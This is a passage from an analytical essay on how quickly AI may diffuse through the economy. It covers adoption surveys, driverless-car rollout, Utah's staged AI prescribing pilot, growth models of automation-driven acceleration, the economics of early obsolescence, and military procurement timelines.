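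### Splitting up jobs

Drexler thinks people overestimate obstacles because they can see an obstacle more easily than a way around it that nobody has tried. The simplest way around is to divide a job into tasks and automate the ones AI can do. Programming is the best example, since AI now writes much of the code while people still decide what to build.

It is also the best evidence of how little this can achieve by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. They compare engineers' work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, building it, and then delivering it and taking responsibility for it. In their view, AI has mainly thinned the middle layer.

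Amdahl's law fits these numbers. Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI made coding instantaneous, a developer would get 1.1 to 2.6 times as much done. A 30% gain would result if coding had taken 23% of the time and now took none.

Release frequency is an imperfect measure because a team can put more into each release. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outer layers won't shrink, because once AI can make a decision, every competitor has the same ability and people move on to harder decisions. That is a good reason to expect continued demand for engineers, but a weaker reason to expect product development to stay slow, since a company could keep all its engineers and still finish each product in half the time.

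### Replacing processes

People can also reach a goal by a different process, without automating the old one. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that of 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Telegraph operators disappeared too, but that was because people switched to other ways of sending messages. Similarly, the homework-help company Chegg laid off staff after students began asking chatbots instead.

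Air traffic control is much harder to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the problems caused by not modernising are now obvious. A student can leave Chegg without asking anyone, but an airline can't adopt a better control system alone, because aircraft and controllers have to use compatible equipment and flights have to stay safe throughout the change.

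A new process may also depend on the one it is meant to replace. The health-records company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. AI may help engineers catch such mistakes earlier, but they first have to find out how the old process produced its records.

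### Replacing slow firms

Drexler's boldest suggestion is to leave slow organisations alone and let new ones replace them. A company that buys valves cares about their price, quality and delivery date, and seldom about how the manufacturer is run. A new manufacturer built around AI can therefore take over the old one's orders. If suppliers and customers are also too rigid, Drexler expects a company to take over their part of the work as well.

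The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour discusses this possibility in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). The post responds to an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI may speed up its own improvement without speeding up its adoption. Schumpeterian displacement means that newcomers drive out established firms. One precedent is the North Carolina cotton mills that opened with electricity while older rivals kept steam.

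Some investors are combining the two approaches by buying ordinary businesses, such as dental practices and accounting firms, and rebuilding them around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is too early to tell whether this will work.

Even a very efficient newcomer needs time to build a factory and win customers. Suppose AI designs a valve factory in a week, but the company waits six months for land and permits and another year for a grid connection. Its customers then test the valves for six months before using them in a water plant, so the first large order comes after about two years. If newcomers then take a tenth of the older firms' remaining sales each year, they will have 41% of the market after five more years. That is much faster than most industries electrified, but it still takes about seven years in total.

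Organisations are hardest to replace when their customers can't leave. A town has one network of water pipes, and a rival company can't cheaply lay another. If the water company is slow, the town has to reform it or persuade the council to hand the network to someone else. New firms can't replace the council or the health authority either. Drexler's approach therefore works best for manufacturers and software companies, and worst for the public bodies that decide whether a project may go ahead.

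### Getting round regulation

Drexler suggests several ways to deal with rules. AI can design products to comply and can fill in the forms. Some new products fall outside existing rules, as most AI has so far. Work can also move to places with more convenient laws, at least when its location doesn't matter.

Uber's history shows that this approach can work but has limits. Newman notes that the company disregarded taxi laws. It often started service before a city had agreed, and by the time officials responded, many residents wanted to keep the service.

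Uber was less successful with driverless cars. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of its test cars because Uber had no permit for them, so Uber moved the cars to Arizona. It could continue testing there, but it still couldn't carry passengers in San Francisco. In March 2018 one of the cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, and Arizona suspended the tests. Uber settled with her family, and in 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division.

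Moving to a place with looser rules works for tasks that people can do anywhere, such as checking a chip design. It fails when the rules depend on where the user is. American doctors generally need a licence in the state where the patient is, and a town's drinking water has to satisfy the authority responsible for that town. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice as another local barrier. Moving doesn't remove liability either, since people who are harmed can still sue.

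Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to go through the slow process of adopting it. Cotra discusses a more general version of this point in conversation with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She accepts that automating every last job would take a long time, because it would depend on the most cautious users. She is more concerned about where the first explosive effects will appear, which depends on the least cautious users. Drexler and Narayanan could therefore both be right about different parts of the economy. Armed forces fall in between, because they have urgent reasons to adopt AI but also elaborate purchasing rules.

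### How far AI has spread

American surveys give very different impressions of how widely people use AI, depending on whom they ask and what they count.

| Measure in the United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who used generative AI | August 2024 | 40% |
| Work hours that involved generative AI | August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| Employees who used AI at work | 2025 | 40% |
| Firms that used AI in at least one business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
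| The same, counting firms by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | November 2025 to January 2026 | 50% to 60% |

The figures for 2024 come from a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their original essay. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives the figure for employees, which had doubled from 20% in 2023. It adds that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level that AI reached in two.

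*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI, and that firms expected this share to rise to 22% within six months. The figures come from a Census Bureau survey that draws on 1.2 million businesses, according to *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (2025). The share is higher when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more.

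Bonney and colleagues found that even among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers used it mainly for writing, analysing documents and finding information. About two-thirds of the firms used AI to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported that it had reduced employment. Firms that used AI more widely also performed better, but this may partly be because well-run firms adopt new technology sooner.

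*A Questionable A.I. Plateau* quotes a press report that put the employment-weighted share at 11%, and falling, in late 2025. That report relied on a narrower question, whether a firm had recently used AI "in producing goods and services", so the difference between 11% and 32% is not evidence of rapid growth. The report also mentions a separate survey in which workplace use fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. A real drop that large in three months seems unlikely, so some of it is probably noise.

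Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI but just 6% see results. The 90% figure can't describe all American firms, most of which are small. The 6% figure depends on what a company counts as a result, but the gap between the two fits the Census finding that most firms use AI narrowly.

### Users and hours

The number of users matters less to the economy than how much work they do with AI. If 40% of workers use AI and it is involved in 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, the average user works with it for 0.5 to 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that an hour of work done with AI is about 25% more productive.

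The economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, who produced the 2024 estimates, estimated that the share of work hours spent using AI had risen to 5.7% by August 2025. At the same 25%, that would raise productivity by about 1.4%. Today's agents can work for hours without supervision, so the time people spend using AI is becoming a poorer guide to how much work it does.

Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* shows that intensity of use is hard to measure. The number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly tripled between November 2024 and November 2025, but visits to its website grew only by a factor of 1.5. The average user may have used it less, or people may have moved from the website to the phone app, which the visit count leaves out.

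Narayanan and Kapoor also report that nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They offer this as evidence that people change their habits slowly. But use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically between quick and slow answers. Users no longer had to change their habits, which is a small example of what Drexler has in mind.

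### Why first use can be fast when reorganisation is slow

An employee at a water company can use a chatbot to draft tomorrow's maintenance report in an afternoon, without consulting anyone. Having AI set the chlorine dose may take the company years, because it has to connect the software to its pumps, decide who takes over when a sensor fails, retrain the night shift and satisfy the health authority.

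Narayanan and Kapoor summarise this as "deployment is not diffusion". People used to learn about a technology while they waited until they could afford the equipment. Nobody has to wait for AI software, which Narayanan and Kapoor think explains why the change feels so sudden. But people still have to learn to use it and reorganise their work.

There are few signs of large-scale reorganisation so far. In March 2025 New York began asking companies that announced mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor found that by late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. In a survey they cite, 21% of more than 1,000 executives had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. Companies can also shrink by hiring fewer people, which layoff notices don't record.

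Such figures don't show that the slow phase will last for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they fit two explanations equally well. Integration may be slow, or the economy may be in the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which firms spend heavily on reorganising before they see a return. The water company would then be paying for training and new software while producing no more water. Electrification followed a similar pattern for decades before productivity surged.

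### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the 2025 essay's main example of slow learning, and their history is now long enough to show what happens after the first success.

| Year | Progress of Google's project, later called Waymo |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| 2018 | Paid rides begin near Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver |
| 2020 | Anyone near Phoenix can ride with nobody at the wheel |
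| 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco |
| 2024 | Service opens to everyone in Los Angeles |
| 2025 | Service begins in Austin and Atlanta, and freeway rides begin in three areas |
| 2026 | Service operates in more than ten American cities |

Google's self-driving car project took nine years to offer paid rides and eleven to open a driverless service to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor count more than two decades of development, since university teams were already racing prototypes in the mid-2000s.

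Much of the wait for self-driving cars comes from the amount of driving needed to show that they are safe. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To be 95% confident that its cars are no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. At 50,000 miles per car each year, that would take 100 cars 50 years, or 2,500 cars two years. But a company can't responsibly put 2,500 cars on the road until it has good evidence from the first 100. Less serious crashes are more common and so provide evidence sooner, and simulation can help, but the fleet still has to grow in steps.

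The steps get faster once the evidence exists. Waymo went from one area to more than ten cities in about six years, with most of the expansion in the last two or three. It also benefited from several of Drexler's bypasses. It sold rides itself, as taxi firms do, so it didn't have to persuade them to change, and it started in Arizona, where the rules were looser.

But Waymo couldn't avoid needing local permission, because its passengers were local. Permission can also be withdrawn quickly. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year. Kapoor and colleagues say that resistance to driverless cars continues even though the cars are safer than human drivers. If so, better AI will do little to shorten the remaining delay,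 which depends on what voters and officials will accept.

### AI prescribing in Utah

In medicine, Utah is trying a faster way to gather evidence. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in stages. The last column shows the highest plausible rate of a serious harm (at 95% confidence) if none had occurred by the end of the stage.

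| Patients | What the doctor does | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Falls as the number of patients grows |

In the first stage, the number of patients can grow only as fast as the doctor can approve prescriptions, but by the last stage it hardly depends on the doctor. If each check takes two minutes, checking 10,000 prescriptions would take 333 hours, while checking a sample of 50 each week would take less than two hours, however many patients the AI treated.

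Five hundred patients may be enough for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, but would be far too few for a drug that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but only after a doctor had originally prescribed them. The state has therefore started where mistakes are least dangerous, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

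The staged design still counts somewhat against their view that consequential uses will take decades. It lets the regulator replace individual approval with a track record, and 500 patients is a small number for an online service. Utah could use longer stages for riskier drugs. However, its permission doesn't cover patients in Nevada. The pilot will spread quickly only if other states accept Utah's evidence instead of requiring the first stage to be repeated with 500 of their own patients.

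### What would count against each view

In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan named several observations that would change his mind. He said skills that AI learned in games or simulations would count against a speed limit if they carried over to open-ended work. He would be most convinced if developers built a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a client's legal complaint, almost entirely in a laboratory. He also said it would be a big shift if a general assistant that could book flights and send emails worked reliably from the start in 2025 or 2026.

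Cotra asked how he would react if AI companies began giving AI authority over broad areas of their own work, including managing teams and making large purchases. He called that "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research is a step in that direction, but it covers only research, and people still supervise it. Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence on the other side. They asked experts to review research papers that leading AI agents had written, and the experts rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones.

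Outside the AI companies, their view would look wrong if AI did a large share of the work in hospitals or law firms within a few years, or if firms built around AI quickly took over several established industries.

Drexler's view would be weaker if models kept improving but the obstacles remained. Software is the best test because it has few legal barriers. If AI agents become far more capable over the next few years and developers still manage only about 30% more releases, splitting up the work will have achieved little. It would also count against his view if the investors who are rebuilding accounting firms around AI had the same costs as their competitors.

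Neither view is easy to refute quickly. Drexler gives no dates, so he can always reply that people haven't found the right bypass yet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades and say 2027 will look much like 2025, so a few slow years support them only weakly.

We would learn more from the time between a technology's first approved use and its tenth. Driverless taxis took about six years to spread from one area to ten cities. If AI prescribing spreads from Utah to ten states within two years, and to drugs riskier than acne creams, regulation will have been much less of a barrier than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the pilot goes well but Utah is still the only state that allows AI prescribing in 2030, institutions that better AI couldn't bypass will have caused the delay.

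## How soon economic growth could speed up

American income per person has a long-run growth rate of about 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. Economists usually call growth explosive when it is roughly ten times that rate. At 20% a year, income would double in less than four years. In some models AI brings explosive growth within a decade, and in others not until the next century. The dates differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how soon machines will do the work that people still do.

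### Savings on existing tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over the next decade, as Jones and Tonetti report. He combined evidence on which tasks AI can do with evidence on how much it saves. In simplified form:

gain in productivity ≈ share of costs affected × average saving

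For example, if AI affected 5% of all costs over ten years and cut them by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. AI would add that much if it affected 20% of costs over ten years and cut them by 35%.

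*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) traces Acemoglu's low figure to two judgments. He expected firms to find only a limited share of tasks worth automating. He also thought the known savings came mostly from tasks that are easy for AI, so using it on harder tasks would save less.

Both judgments reflect the AI of 2024, which couldn't work for hours without supervision. The surveys by Alexander Bick and colleagues imply that AI had raised productivity by about 1.4% by August 2025, already more than Acemoglu expected for the whole decade, though people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. Acemoglu's method also counts only cheaper ways of doing today's tasks and leaves out AI that invents something new or helps build the next machine. Any large acceleration would have to come from those uses.

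### Machines that improve faster than people

Jones and Tonetti include both in a model of the whole economy. In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches a task to machines as soon as that becomes cheaper.

The switch brings no gain at first. Suppose a water company pays $20 to have a worker read a batch of meters, and a machine could do it for the same price. If the company switches and the machine then improves 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the worker would have, the job costs about 30% less by machine than by hand after ten years. If the machine improves 9.5 points faster, the job costs about 60% less.

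Those two rates come from American data. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer and electronics industry, the difference was at least 9.5 percentage points between 1987 and 2017. Private business automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

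In the model, automation then feeds on itself:

1. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research.
2. Research adds to the stock of ideas, but new ideas get harder to find. When the stock doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.
3. A 1% larger stock of ideas makes machines about 4% better (10% if they resemble computers) but makes people only 0.5% better.
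4. Firms therefore hand more tasks to machines. Output rises, and research spending rises with it.

Research in the model uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research as well.

The calibration depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. If private business automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum difference between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also used their judgment to set people's rate of improvement at 0.5% a year, because their data showed only that it was small.

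### Two simulations

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the past pattern of automation in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
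| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030 and almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Long run, if machines take over all tasks | Explosive growth, but not this century | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible, of course. It means that growth has become so fast that the equations no longer describe a real economy.

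Jones and Tonetti also ran both simulations assuming that people will always have to do 3% of tasks. This makes no visible difference for 75 years in the first simulation, but it prevents the explosion in the second, and growth there eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

The second simulation starts in 2020 with the American economy growing at 4.2% a year, which it wasn't. Its date of 2060 is therefore better read as meaning that growth explodes about 40 years after machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers. If that happened in 2030, the explosion would come around 2070. It would come sooner if machines improved faster than the computer industry's did between 1987 and 2017.

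The projections are still changing too. In January, Jones and Tonetti projected that income in 2060 would be 19% above its trend, instead of 13%. In slides from May, Jones projected that the computer-like economy would be growing 13% a year by 2040, instead of just under 10%. But in every version, growth accelerates slowly if past patterns continue.

### Kinds of research that speed each other up

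Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth could become explosive before machines can do every task. They start from the same problem, that ideas get harder to find, and identify two feedback loops that could overcome it. Progress in one kind of research can help other kinds, and higher output can fund more research of every kind.

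An example with invented numbers shows why links between fields matter. Suppose AI does all the research on software and computer chips. A 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.7% improvement in software, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips. Each field alone would run out of momentum, because every round of progress is smaller than the last. Now suppose a 1% improvement in software also improves chips by 0.4%, since better AI designs better chips, and a 1% improvement in chips improves software by 0.5%, since researchers can run more experiments. If software improves by 1% and chips by 0.8%, the next round brings:

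software: 0.7 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1%

chips: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88%

Both improvements are a tenth larger than before, and the next will be a tenth larger again. Together the two fields can keep accelerating, although neither could alone.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They add that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation of other tasks advances fast enough.

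That condition is important. If AI became a thousand times as productive at a fixed 5% of tasks, total output would rise by 41% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one, but by only 5% if it were one half. So when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, large gains in output depend on how fast machines can take over the remaining tasks.

The six years also start only once AI does all software research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. Binder calculates that even a fully automated economy would take roughly a year to double with today's production methods. The simulation is therefore better evidence that partial automation could start an acceleration than that the economy would complete one in six years.

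Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth models and found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone.

### What the dates depend on

| Assumption | Acemoglu's estimate | Past pattern continues | Computer-like economy | Linked research sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
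| What machines take over | A limited share of tasks in ten years | At first, 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year | At first, about 4% of remaining human tasks a year | All software research and 5% of work elsewhere |
| Elasticity of substitution | Not needed to add up savings | 0.3 | 0.3 | Bottlenecks allowed if automation spreads fast enough |
| Can research target bottlenecks? | No new research | No, all ideas go into one stock | No, all ideas go into one stock | Progress in one sector helps research in others |
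| Physical work | Little change | Machines take it over gradually | Machines take it over within decades | Mostly not automated at first |
| Result | Under 0.1 points a year of extra growth | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Explosion around 2060 | Explosion within six years |

Jones and Tonetti give a formula that makes it possible to compare two of these assumptions. It measures how strongly automation feeds on itself:

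strength of feedback ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) ÷ g

Here h is how fast people improve (0.5% a year), x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, σ is the elasticity, and g is the growth of total output at the start (3% a year, including population growth). If the result is above one, growth eventually explodes. Below one, it settles at a steady rate, though this can be high. The formula gives:

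| Tasks automated each year | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% of those people still do | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4% of those people still do | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 strengthens the feedback by a third, while automating tasks at the computer industry's pace doubles it. For the elasticity alone to double the feedback, it would have to be about 0.7, which is as high as the highest estimates for capital and labour. The comparison is rough, because a different elasticity would also change how Jones and Tonetti interpret the historical data. Still, in their model, the pace of automation explains more of the difference in dates than the elasticity does.

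Many people in AI expect automation to move faster than it has even in the computer industry. At that industry's rate of 4% a year, the number of tasks that people still do halves in about 17 years. For machines to take over 90% of those tasks in ten years, firms would have to automate about 21% of the remaining tasks each year, about five times that rate.

The blog Bayesian Investor predicts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It interprets Jones's slower scenario as implying that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement to this difference in timing. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergartens for at least several decades, but Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about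 2030 at any such task that growth requires.

The evidence that growth could speed up by 2030 is thin. The blog argues that rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical work, but few of the humanoid robots sold in 2026 went to factories, and machines are still poor at repairs done by touch. Jones and Tonetti's historical data are also weak evidence. They end in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for computers, so they contain almost nothing about machines that can learn many kinds of task.

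If capable robots arrived in 2030, growth of 30% by 2040 would be plausible. Binder estimates that total output might at first take several years to double, but that would still leave some time before 2040 for growth to speed up. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about when machines will be able to do physical work cheaply and reliably, rather than how the economy would respond.

### A century of technology in a decade

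A different approach is to forecast technology instead of GDP. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring as much technological progress in less than ten years as people would have made in a century at the recent pace. They include scientific discoveries and other new ideas in this progress.

Their calculation starts with a standard formula for research, in which S is research effort and A is the level of technology:

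growth of technology ∝ S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which gives technology growth of 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4). Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take growth of 12.5% a year. To reach that rate immediately, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold rather than 10-fold, because researchers working in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's work. Effort would then have to grow by 40% a year to sustain the rate as ideas get harder to find, which is another 29-fold increase over ten years. Altogether, research effort would have to increase about 600-fold.

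MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than that. They estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing 25-fold a year, with better models contributing a factor of 10 and more computing power to run them a factor of 2.5. In their conservative scenario, it grows only fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, which would still multiply it about 10 million times in a decade.

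These figures are based on the assumption that a smarter model is equivalent to more researchers, which is hard to verify. But the argument would hold even if the conservative estimate were 10,000 times too high, because the corrected figure would still exceed the 600-fold increase.

Research also needs experiments, which is a more serious problem. Suppose thinking and experiments each account for half the cost of research. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one, ten million times as much thinking would raise total research effort about 3,000-fold without any more experiments. If the elasticity is one half, it would only double research effort. A 600-fold increase would then require 300 times as many experiments, or the same number of experiments with 300 times the value. To run that many more experiments, laboratories would have to expand by about 77% a year for ten years,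 which is close to the fastest growth Binder calculates for a fully automated economy after allowing for construction delays. At the lower elasticity, a century of progress in a decade would therefore also need something like an industrial explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments, equipment and physical labour will slow research down, but argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computing can make up for slow progress in particle physics or drug development. This argument works for counting discoveries, but less well for a product that needs several fields to advance together. For example, excellent control software won't give a town a better water plant if the plant's membranes still foul every summer.

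Discoveries then have to spread. If a technology takes 20 years to come into wide use, the last inventions of a century at the usual pace are widely used by year 120. If AI compressed that century of invention into ten years without speeding up adoption, they would be widely used by year 30. The whole process would be four times as fast, even though invention was ten times as fast. AI could also shorten the 20 years, but by less where people have to rebuild factories or change laws.

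Some of the delay comes from fixed schedules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA held a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been partly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people use that time better, but a council or court would still have far more to decide in each session.

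### What GDP can miss

Large physical changes could occur even if a forecast of slow GDP growth is correct. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, and that share often shrinks as the product becomes abundant.

Suppose a country spends 0.1% of its income on household robots, and ten years later it buys 100 times as many a year at a price 95% lower. Its spending on robots would be only five times as high, and the increase in robots would add about 1% to real GDP over the decade. Computers are a real example, since the share of income spent on them is shrinking even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, according to Jones and Tonetti.

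GDP also leaves out most of the value of better health. A cheap pill that prevented a common cancer might even lower GDP at first, if hospitals sold fewer expensive treatments. Conversable Economist points out that discussions of AI focus heavily on jobs and output and much less on possible gains in health, where AI's ability to draw on a vast body of knowledge could be especially useful.

AI can also cause harm before it speeds up growth. Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can stop a whole chain. An attacker who used AI to break into the financial system could do enormous damage in a year when GDP statistics looked normal.

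GDP can also exaggerate progress. It counts a new factory as output but doesn't subtract the old factory it replaces. If companies replaced their equipment every five years instead of every 20, GDP would include all the extra equipment produced, even though much of it only replaced equipment that still worked. Net domestic product, which subtracts the value that buildings and equipment lose each year, would then be a better measure.

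### A factory outclassed after five years

Faster design and construction would make this kind of waste more common. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a membrane factory. The factory would cost $300 million to build and $20 million a year to run, and it would last 30 years. The company borrows at 5%.

If the factory stays competitive for 30 years, it has to earn $19.5 million a year above its running costs to repay the investment. If somebody invents a better process and factories using it open five years later, competition pushes the price of membranes down to the full cost of the new process, including building the new factories. The effect on the old factory depends on how low that price is.

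| Full yearly cost of the same output by the new process | What the old factory does after year five | What it must earn above running costs in each of the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| No new process | Carries on as before | $19.5 million |
| $25 million | Keeps running and earns $5 million a year | $56.5 million |
| $15 million | Closes | $69.3 million |

A company that expects competitors to outclass it therefore needs to charge far more in the early years, and may not build at all if customers won't pay that much. A town that owns its only water plant has no competitor to force down its prices, so it can keep the old plant running for as long as that is cheaper than replacing it, as the owners of steam mills did. The town may still regret having taken out a 30-year loan to build the plant.

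One response is to build something cheaper that doesn't last as long. Assuming the same running costs as the 30-year factory, a $120 million factory with a five-year life would have to earn $27.7 million a year above those costs. That would be worse in a stable industry, where the 30-year factory needs only $19.5 million, but much better in an industry that changes every five years. Companies might also lease equipment, or build in small modules that they can replace separately.

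Changes in lead time matter as much as the pace of invention. Suppose a better process appears every five years. If every factory takes five years to build, a company that starts in year 0 opens in year 5 and its first superior rival opens in year 10, so the company leads for five years. If every factory takes one year to build, the company opens in year 1 and the rival in year 6, so it still leads for five years. But if lead times fall from five years to one before the rival starts building, the company opens in year 5 and the rival in year 6, so it leads for only one year. Companies lose most when they commit to a slow project just before everyone else learns to build quickly.

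Companies that expect lead times to fall have a reason to delay investment, and if many do, investment slows just as the technology improves. The incentive to wait is much stronger for power stations and water mains, which take decades to pay for themselves, than for robots that earn back their price within weeks.

Early obsolescence could also change what companies invent. In a standard model of competition between innovators, an invention is worth:

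yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance that a rival replaces it)

With an interest rate of 5%, an invention that rivals take 20 years on average to replace is worth ten years of profit. If they take five years, it is worth only four years of profit. Bazzichi and colleagues use a model with this effect to study how AI changes the choice between safe, incremental research and riskier attempts to combine distant ideas. AI makes the riskier research easier, so at first companies do more of it. But AI also helps their rivals, and when machines do enough of the research, the fear of rapid replacement can push companies back towards small improvements. Technology may still advance faster, because the small improvements come more often, but in some simulations it slows down.

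## How much faster military forces could change

The American armed forces wait more than a decade for most major new weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, which will together cost more than $2.4 trillion. Among the largest, 43 have delivered a usable weapon, taking an average of 11 years from the start of the programme. Another 17 haven't delivered one yet and are expected to take more than 12 years.

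These figures measure the time to "initial operational capability", when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The full lead time is longer. For example, the Navy wants 73 hovercraft to carry equipment ashore and had received 15 by August 2025. The contractor delivers four a year, so the last would arrive around 2040. The averages also leave out 15 programmes whose dates are missing or secret, including some so late that officials are drawing up new schedules.

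### Where the time goes

GAO doesn't divide its averages among the stages, but its accounts of individual programmes describe long delays in all five.

| Stage | Programme | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Ocean surveillance ship | About 20% of the functional design was complete in January 2026, and the contract requires all of it before construction starts |
| Development | Control system for GPS satellites | More than 13 years and $7 billion, after which the Air Force recommended cancelling it |
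| Production | Virginia-class attack submarines | The shipyards build one a year, half the Navy's goal |
| Deployment | Columbia-class missile submarine | About 19 months from planned delivery to planned readiness |
| Adaptation | New engines for the B-52 bomber | About 14 years from the start of the project to first use |

These are separate programmes, several of them in trouble, so adding their times together doesn't give the length of a typical project. The history of a single weapon better shows how much time AI could save. In 2012 the Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, and it first flew a year later. Development and testing then took until 2019, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Even if AI had done the first year's work instantly, the Navy would still have waited six years. It decided to retire the helicopter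 in 2024.

Some delays come from starting programmes before the technology is ready. The Pentagon has a faster route for programmes that should take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025 depended on immature technology. Many of those 18 then struggled to deliver anything that soldiers could use. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. AI could help engineers find out sooner which technologies won't work, though they would still have to test them in conditions close to combat.

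### How drones change in Ukraine

Ukraine took one to two years to approve a new unmanned system before 2022, and now takes as little as two weeks. If a workshop needs four weeks to modify a drone, it can finish eight rounds of changes in a year with two-week approvals, but not even one round with an eighteen-month approval.

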